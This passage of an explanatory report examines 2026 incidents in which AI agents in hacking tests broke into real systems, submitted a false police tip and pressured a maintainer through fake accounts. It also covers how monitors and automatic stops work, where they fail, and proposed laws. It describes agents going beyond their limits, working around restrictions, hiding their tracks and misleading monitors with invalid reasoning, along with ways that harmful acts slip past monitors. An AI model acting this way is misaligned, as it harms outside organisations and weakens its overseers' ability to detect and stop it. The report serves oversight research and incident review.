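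OpenAI does not break down the 5 hours and 34 minutes further. Working out what the alert meant, including any wait before someone opened it, probably took most of that time. The alert showed only unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service, and staff connected it to ExploitGym later. OpenAI says it stopped the tests shortly after investigating, which suggests the decision to stop them was fast. All three of its alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at a weekend, and 12:03 UTC was 5:03 in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The company does not say whether the timing slowed its response.

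An incomplete clean-up had made the agents' work easier. The earlier runs had ended, but their agents had left key material and code in the package service's storage, so the system was still unsafe. In one of that day's runs, agents based on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

### Ten days to finish the shutdown

Stopping the runs left in place what the agents had built. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that had served as message boards. The account from 16:48 remained active until 00:55, more than seven hours after the shutdown began, and any agent still running during that time could have used it.

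By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from starting anywhere and cut the research agents off from the package service. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away its weights, the files that contain the trained model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family.

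That checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI describes no harm from it. But it was still available six days after staff reported that the family had been shut down, and almost ten days after they began to stop the runs. Most of the delay in this last stage came from carrying out the shutdown, because OpenAI had no complete list of what it needed to stop.

### What a test with reduced safeguards can show

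The test conditions made trouble more likely than in ordinary use. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic reviews that customers get. Many had impossible tasks, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. OpenAI never meant to release that model, but METR attributes about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

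OpenAI later repeated the test with the system prompt and harness from its products, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and they favour OpenAI's own products. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, and they might never have found each other. The incident therefore can't show how often agents in ordinary businesses will behave like this, but even one agent with a login to the shop's database could do serious damage.

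The incident reveals more about people's decisions than about the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. Those safeguards did not affect whether the May observation reached the right managers, whether the June run continued or who approved the July restart. Other organisations make the same kinds of decision with far fewer security staff. Their task is easier in one respect, because an agent that scanned an online shop's network would look suspicious at once, while signs of hacking are hard to interpret in a hacking test.

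Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes, and its scope also excluded the events of May and late July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying". An outside review of the June decision could establish what the on-call staff knew, what a stop would have disrupted and whether they had the authority to order one. It could also count the alerts that the same staff handled well, since one famous failure doesn't show how they handled the others.

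## What do other agent failures show about human intervention?

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests, starting in April. Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins before the search, and neither had the two organisations it managed to reach.

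Anthropic found a fourth such case in August. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught agents targeting outsiders while its test was still running. Claude also sent a false murder tip to a police website. The table compares these six incidents.

| Incident | Time to harm | Who or what noticed | How long that took | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic, in old records | About seven months | Unknown |
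| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company, April 2026 or later | Unknown, but within runs of 10 to 34 hours | Anthropic, in old records | Exact time unknown; under four months | Unknown; the agent did not stop when it recognised that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes harmful software, April 2026 or later | Under an hour | The software library's automated security | About an hour; under four months for Anthropic | The library removed the software; what ended the agent's run is unknown |
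| An internal Anthropic model breaks into a company's application, June 2026 | Unknown | The agent, then Anthropic | Unknown for the agent; three to eight weeks for Anthropic | The agent stopped by itself |
| AISI's test agents target outsiders, 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI found no resulting harm | A software maintainer and AISI's security monitoring | Unknown for the maintainer; about three days for AISI | The maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the runs |
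| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip, 18 July 2026 | Moments to send; detectives never received it | Anthropic | Unknown; at most 81 days | The website marked the tip as spam |

In the first five incidents, people had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' agents normally have. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, but better evidence of how people find out that an agent has gone wrong.

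### Harm within moments

An agent can submit a form instantly and usually can't take it back. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form there to indicate that it might have information about a case.

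Only an approval gate would have let an operator read the form before the agent sent it. The random selection made things worse because nobody had considered whether an agent should be on that page.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on another real website and working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Blocking one route therefore does not guarantee that an agent will stop. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the permission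 instead of relying on someone to watch.

Mythos 5's software did its damage in about an hour. The agent uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it before PyPI's automated security removed it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them, and the agent used that company's credentials to get into more of its systems.

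Few human teams would have removed the package faster, but the removal still came too late for those 15 systems. It prevented only further installations. PyPI could not halt the agent or cancel the credentials the agent had taken.

According to unconfirmed reports, agents have also deleted data in ordinary use, including a database on Replit in July 2025, a Meta researcher's inbox in February 2026 and PocketOS's database in April 2026. Until someone confirms the times, it's unclear how late any attempts to stop the agents came.

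### Long runs that nobody watched

The four break-ins in Anthropic's tests left far more time to act. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic puts each run at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An operator who needed 15 minutes to respond could have interrupted any run long before it ended, if something had prompted them to look.

Nobody was looking for attacks on real companies because everyone believed the test machines had no internet connection, and Anthropic had told the models the same. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. The shop could make the same mistake by assuming its agent's login is read-only. It can check this in a minute by using that login to try to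 change a dummy record.

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its hacking tests that day, had identified three incidents by Friday, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday. Almost all of the delay came before anyone suspected a problem, so a faster stop procedure would have saved very little time.

Both discoveries also depended on a prompt from outside. OpenAI's announcement led to the first review, which missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts showed the January break-in, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, the evaluator it had asked to investigate. Without a public scandal or an outside investigation to prompt it, a deployer might never have searched.

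The first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 85 years of full-time work.

It is still unclear whether anyone saw signs of trouble earlier. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked again whether anyone at the company or Irregular had observed unusual activity before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's earlier response had not addressed the first question. Anthropic has said that neither company knew about the open connection, but someone could have seen odd traffic without understanding it.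 The tests needed better detection if nobody saw anything, or a clearer rule about what to do next if somebody did.

The false police tip went unreported for 81 days. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the website's records. Fortune does not report when Anthropic discovered the tip, so it is unclear how many of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about it. The delay did little damage, but if the website had forwarded the tip, detectives could have spent weeks pursuing it.

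### Agents that get stuck

Most of these agents went wrong after getting stuck. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target before it found a real company with the same name. The internal model couldn't reach its target. Because of faulty instructions, some of AISI's agents treated their tasks as having no permitted solution. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been stuck.

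Getting stuck is therefore a useful early warning, and it is much easier to detect than a bad intention. The shop could pause its agent after five failed attempts at the same step and have the operator check what it is doing. Most of these pauses would be unnecessary, since agents often fail harmlessly, but they would take only a few minutes of work. This warning would not have helped with the police form, because the agent submitted it without apparent difficulty.

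### Three days to notice and one hour to stop

UK AISI had a working alarm and people who responded to it. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 attempts. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

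The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped the related tests, disabled internal access to the most capable models and isolated the machines.

AISI's staff acted quickly compared with OpenAI's five and a half hours on 19 July. They stopped the agent before they fully understood it, then spent the following hours and days working out what had happened across all the runs. The comparison is imperfect because the scale was smaller than at OpenAI, but the Knight Capital case also supports stopping first and investigating afterwards.

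Detection still took much longer than the stop. If the first unsanctioned action came at midday on 25 July and the alert at 9 a.m. on 28 July, detection took 69 hours and the stop at most one. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had deliberately allowed internet access because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough.

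Ending a run did not remove everything it had produced, either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI had to work with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent left behind.

### A person who refused in time

The maintainer of the software project refused a dangerous request, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. This is the clearest case among the six of a person preventing harm. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment made for such material.

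The maintainer had several advantages over someone clicking through permission prompts. The code came from a stranger, the maintainer presumably knew the project well, and nothing could enter the project without approval. A person who has just approved 50 harmless commands from a familiar agent has less reason to be suspicious. This explanation is an inference from one case, but it fits the finding that people who know the subject catch more defects.

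However, the maintainer could only refuse the code, not stop the agent. Because the agent used fake accounts, outsiders had no obvious way to learn that AISI was running it, so the refusal did not directly lead to the agent being stopped. After someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

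An agent that acts on public websites should therefore state who runs it and how to reach them. If the shop's agent emails suppliers, each message could include the operator's phone number. An outsider who noticed a mistake would then have someone to call, though only while the agent was using its own identity.

### Evidence that people misread

People can misjudge what an agent was doing even after the event. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model does not act as intended. Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, and Anthropic largely accepted that Claude believed this. Six weeks later, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

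By then, Anthropic had restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised the attack.

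Typing a doubt into the conversation may therefore not be enough, because the agent could acknowledge the doubt and carry on. If the shop's operator suspects that the agent is merging the wrong customer records, it is safer to pause the agent before discussing them.

Asking the agent whether an action is harmful is no substitute for stopping it either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They also warn that the models' invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and in a later trial Mythos 5's reasoning did mislead one of Anthropic's automated monitors.

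OpenAI's on-call staff had made a different mistake in June, when they correctly identified the agents' activity but let the test continue. In both situations, a plausible explanation made the activity seem less urgent. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A deployer can apply the same principle to alerts by deciding whether to pause an agent based on what it has done, and investigating its reasons afterwards.

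### Agents that stopped, or tried to

For most of its run, Anthropic's internal model treated the systems it reached as part of the exercise. It stopped its attack when it identified one as unrelated. No person intervened, and Anthropic discovered the episode weeks later.

Anthropic first took this as a sign that newer models might respond more appropriately, but later experiments weakened that interpretation. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same episode, the model continued the attack on most attempts, so the original stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This improvement is still far from enough to replace an external stop.

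According to Anthropic's summary of the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abort its task and couldn't. If its request to stop had reached a person, they might have ended the run before any harm. Deployers should give an agent a simple way to give up that also sends someone a message. This control takes almost no effort to add and works without anyone watching, but only when the agent recognises the problem.

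### Why successful stops rarely become public

If the shop's operator refuses to delete 12,000 records, no customer complains, the shop has nobody to notify and journalists have nothing to report. The operator may not know that the request was dangerous, and the log records only another refusal. A deletion that goes ahead harms people and often leads to an investigation. The maintainer's refusal became public because it was part of an incident that AISI had other reasons to disclose.

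Even companies that publish a lot give near misses little space. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company found various faults in its test environments that models had exploited, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. To learn how people notice trouble, researchers would need a timeline for each of these cases as well as for the serious ones.

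The effect on the public record can be large. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that people stop in time, and suppose that a failure is *k* times as likely to become public as a success. The share of successes among public cases is then:

P = s / (s + k(1 − s))

A person clearly prevented the harm in one of the six incidents in the table, so P is one-sixth. If successes and failures were equally likely to become public, people would be stopping about 17% of dangerous actions in time. If failures were five times as likely as successes to become public, the share would be 50%, and at 50 times it would be 91%. Six cases are too few for an estimate, and even 600 would not give one without some idea of *k*.

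Unnoticed failures distort the record in the other direction. The January break-in would be missing from it if Anthropic had not gathered transcripts for METR. Public lists of incidents also lag. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September in an international incident monitor, lists three affected organisations. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident eight days later.

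The known cases come mostly from organisations with security teams and the means to search their records. A small shop whose agent corrupts a few hundred addresses may blame a software bug or never find out. Known incidents are therefore concentrated in testing partly because of who looks for them, although the missing safeguards and the instruction to attack also made trouble more likely there.

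A deployer can avoid some of this bias by keeping its own log of near misses. Whenever the shop's operator refuses or interrupts a harmful action, the shop should record when the action began, when someone noticed, when it stopped and what the shop would otherwise have lost. The shop should also check a random sample of completed jobs for harm that nobody noticed, since a log of only successful stops would overstate how reliably the operator catches harm.

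## Can automatic monitors and stops act when people are too slow?

Most of the delay in the known incidents came before anyone realised that an agent had gone wrong. Automated monitors, which check an agent's actions, reasoning or internal activity, can shorten that delay. Some monitors only alert a person, who must still assess the problem and stop the agent. Others block an action before it runs.

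### OpenAI's one-hour procedure

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began to monitor far more of the agents in its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. If they flag something, automated investigators take over, using more and more computing power as a concern escalates. They examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
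3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after it surfaces the activity.
4. If the activity has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, on-call staff correctly traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because the alert was accurate. However, OpenAI does not define "false positive", and a tired engineer might apply the term to any alert they would expect from a hacking test. Similarly, Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

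The two periods add up to an hour, counted from when the monitoring flags the activity. That might be almost immediately for a blatant attack, but it could be hours after the first step if each step looks harmless. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each session only after it ended, within 30 minutes, so harm in the first minute of a ten-hour session could go unreviewed for over ten hours.

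The table assumes that the monitoring surfaces the activity immediately and that staff then use the full hour.

| Course of events | How long it takes | Effect of a stop after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent deletes 12,000 records | 20 seconds | None |
| Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and post them on their message board | 26 minutes | Too late to keep the credentials from other agents |
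| The shop's agent leaks the details of 12,000 customers | 4 hours | Protects 9,000 customers |
| Agents go from running code at Hugging Face to administrator-level access | Under 13 hours | Could prevent most of the escalation |

A response time of an hour is therefore fast enough to limit a long intrusion but too slow to stop a quick deletion. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of OpenAI's alert would have come about two hours before the agents read 956 secrets.

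OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by workload. If the shop's agent used $100 of model time on a job, a similar monitor would add about $20. Having an operator review all 12,000 merges would cost $6,000 on the earlier assumptions.

### Would the monitor have caught the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first got Hugging Face to disclose credentials at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have had to go out before 04:38 on 10 July.

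The timeline in OpenAI's technical report makes this plausible. The agents regained internet access about 76 hours before the breach and restarted their message board about 61 hours before it. At about 44 hours before, they ran code in an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Catching any one of these events would have been enough. OpenAI does not identify the event that would have triggered the page, so the monitor might still have missed the earliest signs.

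The claim is OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, made after it had studied the incident. To review past runs, the company improved its monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour that had occurred. If the current system includes those improvements, it has been tested on a case that helped to shape it. OpenAI also doesn't report how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not seen, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, and would count false alarms.

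Even a timely page might not have stopped the agents, just as June's alert had not. The estimate supports the claim that the monitor would have detected the trouble, but stopping the agents would have required the new pause rule.

### Stopping when nobody answers

OpenAI is also working on software that would terminate a test if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. At present, an agent keeps running while a page goes unanswered.

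The shop could gain a lot from such a rule. In its slowest drill, the operator was at lunch and the response took 69 minutes, enough time for the agent to leak the details of 3,450 customers. Suppose software detected the leak after three minutes, waited five minutes for an answer and needed two more to stop every copy of the agent. The response would then take ten minutes, and the agent would leak the details of 500 customers.

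OpenAI's eventual goal is a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had described this work to two members of Congress, but that people still made the decision to shut down for the time being.

An automatic shutdown must also reach every agent. OpenAI took almost ten days to finish its shutdown in July because it lacked a complete list of what to stop. It is now developing tools that can find and halt tests across the company by workload, type of agent or task.

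Anthropic already stops some agents without waiting for a person. In its internal hacking tests, a classifier flags attempts to probe aggressively or escape the test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. The system then blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts someone. This trigger suits an automatic stop because it is narrow and ending a test usually does little damage.

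The shop could use the same order when its agent tries to contact an unfamiliar address. During a merge, a safer automatic stop would block new changes and let the database finish or undo the current transaction.

### How much sabotage Anthropic's monitors catch

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for monitors that review an agent's work afterwards. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the behaviour of agents that its staff ran on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how often one of these monitors flagged different kinds of material.

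| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Attempts at a hidden harmful task, from the SHADE-Arena benchmark | 94–97% |
| Hard cases from another benchmark, MonitorBench | 87% |
| The same hard cases after a long harmless record | 63% |
| The same hard cases with long harmless records before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that a human tester devised | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

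The 32% probably understates how well the monitor works in practice, because Anthropic runs it many times during a long session. The figures still show that an agent's harmless work can hide a harmful act from a monitor. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses without being told about them, so the protection depends partly on keeping them secret.

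An earlier version of the monitor gave its verdict without reasoning first. Adding reasoning raised detection of the hardest buried cases from 5% to 32%, but also raised the share of ordinary traffic flagged from 0.3% to 1%.

Anthropic therefore uses a second stage that discards 95% of these flags. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. To test this stage, the company planted five records of simulated sabotage in a day's traffic. Four reached the researchers, but five cases are too few to establish a reliable rate.

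The second stage has also discarded warnings about real damage. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because Anthropic had designed it to prioritise the most serious risks. A shop that adopted a similar filter would need to adjust it for the harm it fears most, such as lost customer records.

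Monitors also can't catch misbehaviour where they aren't running. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it overlooked its models' break-ins until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. The break-ins happened in tests, and Anthropic had acknowledged in its April update that its monitoring did not cover most tests. OpenAI's monitors had the same gap. Neither failure is much evidence of how well the monitors work where they do run.

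### Blocking an action before it runs

Only a control that acts before the tool call can prevent a deletion that takes 20 seconds. Claude Code's auto mode, one such control, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave auto mode a harder test by inserting made-up attacks into real coding sessions.

Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, mainly by giving its classifier more information about what it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that auto mode had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than anything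 Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so the 7% does not predict the miss rate in ordinary use.

Auto mode also blocked three actions by agents at work inside Anthropic:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips.
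- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

The second case resembles the deletions that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flagged but did not bring to anyone's attention. A block would have prevented the damage even if no researcher had read the warning. However, Anthropic selected these three successes and does not list any harmful actions that auto mode let through.

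OpenAI's main evidence for auto-review, the equivalent in Codex, is a preliminary finding that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run the company checked. OpenAI gives no rate, and catching most actions may not be enough to stop an agent that keeps trying. Suppose an agent makes ten separate harmful attempts and a monitor has a 7% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 52% if the agent may continue after every block, but only 7% if the first block ends the session. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, so a deployer can gain more from a strict response to a block than from a better classifier.

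A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs measured a different danger, instructions that an attacker hides in what an agent reads. The testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded with full access and about 6% with auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The monitor probably contributed little to that result, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time even without it. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

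### False alarms

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 94% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 94 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. A person who spent ten minutes on each alert would need nearly 1,700 hours to assess them all, and would soon learn to dismiss them.

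False alarms are less disruptive when software blocks an action and the agent finds another way to do its job. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions had a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing down legitimate tasks. But it doesn't report how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, so the figure could also reflect many small interruptions to legitimate work.

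A shop can reasonably accept more false alarms when the monitor only blocks an action or pauses the agent briefly than when it pages someone in the middle of the night. For example, it could let one monitor block deletions that look even slightly suspicious and page the operator only after repeated blocks.

### Errors that the agent and its monitor share

OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models to watch their own models. If two monitors each miss 7% of harmful actions, together they miss about 0.5% if their errors are independent, but still 7% if they miss the same actions. A monitor built on a similar model could also accept the same bad justification that led the agent to act.

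A model monitoring another copy of itself might even cover for it. Anthropic tested this with scenarios that gave the monitor a reason to overlook the other copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. The scenarios were few and probably unrealistic, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the grading. Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading records from training and tests, some chosen at random, and found few important misses.

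These checks make deliberate collusion by current models less likely, but they don't rule out ordinary shared mistakes. A deployer can reduce that risk by adding controls that involve no judgment, such as a read-only login or an hourly cap.

### Monitors that rely on readable reasoning

Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. It works best if the model writes down what it intends, and training can make it less likely to do so. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when models were penalised for "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued but the models hid their intent.

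Companies can also apply such pressure by accident. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the model's reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) raises the problem that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning.

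There is some evidence that the method still works. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated scorer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor flagged 97% of attempts at a hidden task even after the company had removed direct discussion of the hidden goal from the reasoning. OpenAI's classifiers also inspect the model's internal activity, so they don't depend entirely on what it writes. Later models may still be harder to read.

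The shop depends less than an AI company does on being able to read an agent's reasoning. An AI company that fears subtle sabotage of its research may need to know why an agent changed a line of code. The shop mainly needs to know that a command will delete 12,000 records, which software can determine from the command and the database.

### What people still have to decide

Before an agent starts, people have to decide which actions the software blocks, how much suspicion justifies a pause and how long an alert may go unanswered. Software can instantly apply the earlier comparison between a needless stop and a late one, but someone at the shop has to estimate how much harm each would do.

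People are better suited to restarting an agent than to stopping it, because a restart is usually less urgent. Restarting is also easy to get wrong, as OpenAI found when it resumed its tests in July. The company now plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. The shop's software could halt the agent without approval, but only a named person should be able to restart it, after checking the cause and repairing the data.

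Someone also has to check that the monitor is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of dangerous content. Reviewers received no flagged material, and finding the dangerous content later required going back to the raw transcripts. The case involved chats rather than agents, but a monitor on the shop's agent could also fail unnoticed, because a week without alerts looks the same whether the agent behaved well or the monitor was off.

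OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. The shop could do this on a small scale by using the agent's login to try to delete a dummy record once a week. The software should block the attempt, page the operator, and halt the agent if the operator doesn't answer.

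## Do laws and standards require proof that an agent can be stopped in time?

Few rules require a deployer to test how quickly it can stop an agent. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, requires a company to prove that it can do so within a set time. Both deal mainly with whether an agent has a stop mechanism and who may use it.

### The EU's rules

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure only for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An agent that tidies a customer database would not normally be high-risk. If the shop bought an agent that ranks job applicants, the provider (the company that developed it) would have to build in the stop, and the shop would have to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the agent.

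Article 9 also requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using measures and probability thresholds that the provider set beforehand. A careful provider could commit to a stop that works within ten seconds in 99% of attempts. But the Act lets the provider choose the measures, so it could test that the stop button works without testing how long a person takes to notice trouble and press it.

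The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Constantin reports that since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has also allowed the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, including one that agents run on. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. This power suits a model that has proved dangerous over weeks, but it could not interrupt a leak that lasts four hours.

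The General Data Protection Regulation, an older law, comes closer to the shop's situation. It covers almost anyone who handles personal data in the EU, whether an employee or an AI agent deletes the records. Where appropriate, Article 32 calls for regular tests of security measures and the ability to restore personal data "in a timely manner" after an incident, but it doesn't specify a number of hours. A tested backup would do much to meet these requirements, even if nobody could stop the agent.

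### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the US government order a stop directly. The bill, H.R. 9917, is sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It was introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had written it before the announcement. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a summary page, listed the bill as in committee in late August.

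The bill covers a company only if all three of these conditions hold:

- It operates an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

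The shop would not qualify, but the company that supplies its agent's model might. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

A covered company would need the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One type is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. These other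 incidents count even if they cause no damage, so the Secretary could act early if somebody noticed the problem.

The bill sets no deadline in hours for the stop. After an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users and confirm that it has complied. The fixed deadlines are 15 days to report an incident and 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime.

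A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and up to $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine equals about 15 days of revenue from the technology for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about three and a half hours for one that earns $50 billion. Because the fines are set by the day, they also give a company little reason to act minutes sooner.

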